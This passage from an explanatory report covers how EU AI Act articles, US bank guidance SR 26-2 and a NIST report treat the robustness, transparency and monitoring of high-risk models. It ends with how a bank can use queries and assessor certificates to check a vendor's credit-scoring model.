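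Article 15 also covers unintended errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to distribution shift, which may result from something as ordinary as a new X-ray machine. A model can also shift its own training data through a feedback loop. For example, if the lender retrains only on people it approved, each model's mistakes affect what the next one can learn. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

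The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply without supplying SHAP values, and supplying them would not by itself show that the system is robust.

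The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. The plan could include attribution monitoring, but the provider would also need outcome data to tell whether accuracy has changed. Financial institutions can build these elements into monitoring they already do under financial services law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

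Lenders and hospitals have some time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 15, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scores, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product law, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by the applicable date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

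The postponement does not mention the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But it delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

### What US authorities recommend

US banking guidance refers to interpretability more directly but does not require it. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance, known as SR 26-2, with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026. Checking a model includes assessing its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. The guidance suggests that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

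The guidance also recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes, continued monitoring, and critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. These recommendations suit an assurance case because a developer's explanation of a model is weaker evidence if nobody had the standing to challenge it. The guidance does not prescribe an attribution method or a test for manipulated inputs.

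SR 26-2 is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it would apply to a boosted-tree credit score but not to a chatbot that discusses loans. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced a plan to ask how banks use AI, including the excluded types.

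NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to survey problems in monitoring, and does not set requirements. It treats monitoring whether a system still works as intended separately from monitoring for attacks and misuse, and lists drift detection among the unsolved problems. It found that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage. The report is mainly about generative AI, but it gives a lender little reason to think that following an official monitoring method would be enough to support its claim.

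### Models bought from a vendor

A bank that buys a model may have to justify using it even though the bank can't see its parameters. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to bought models as to those a bank builds itself. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank should also document and justify any adjustments it makes.

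The buyer can do some of this through queries. If the vendor allows enough of them, it can calculate approximate SHAP values and compare them over time, using its own early applications as the reference. It also has the repayment records, which are the best evidence of concept drift. In the contract, it can ask for notice of every model update, a sample or summary of the training data, and a report from an assessor who has examined the parameters.

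Queries can help support the claim about utilisation. The buyer scores each application twice, once as reported and once with utilisation raised by the bound, and approves it automatically only if both versions pass. If higher utilisation never raises the vendor's score, every value in between will pass too. Anyone who understated utilisation by no more than the bound and got automatic approval would then have qualified with the true figure.

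The buyer cannot assume that the score behaves this way. The earlier model with two small trees refuses applicants with utilisation between 0.50 and 0.52 of their credit limit and approves those on either side. With a bound of 0.04, an applicant who reports 0.49 is approved at both 0.49 and 0.53, but the model would refuse someone whose true utilisation is 0.51.

An assessor with access to the trees could find such a band, or prove that none exists. If the assessor certifies that higher utilisation never raises the score, the buyer can establish the claim for each application with two queries, without seeing the parameters. The certificate would apply only to that version of the model, so the vendor would need a new one after each update.
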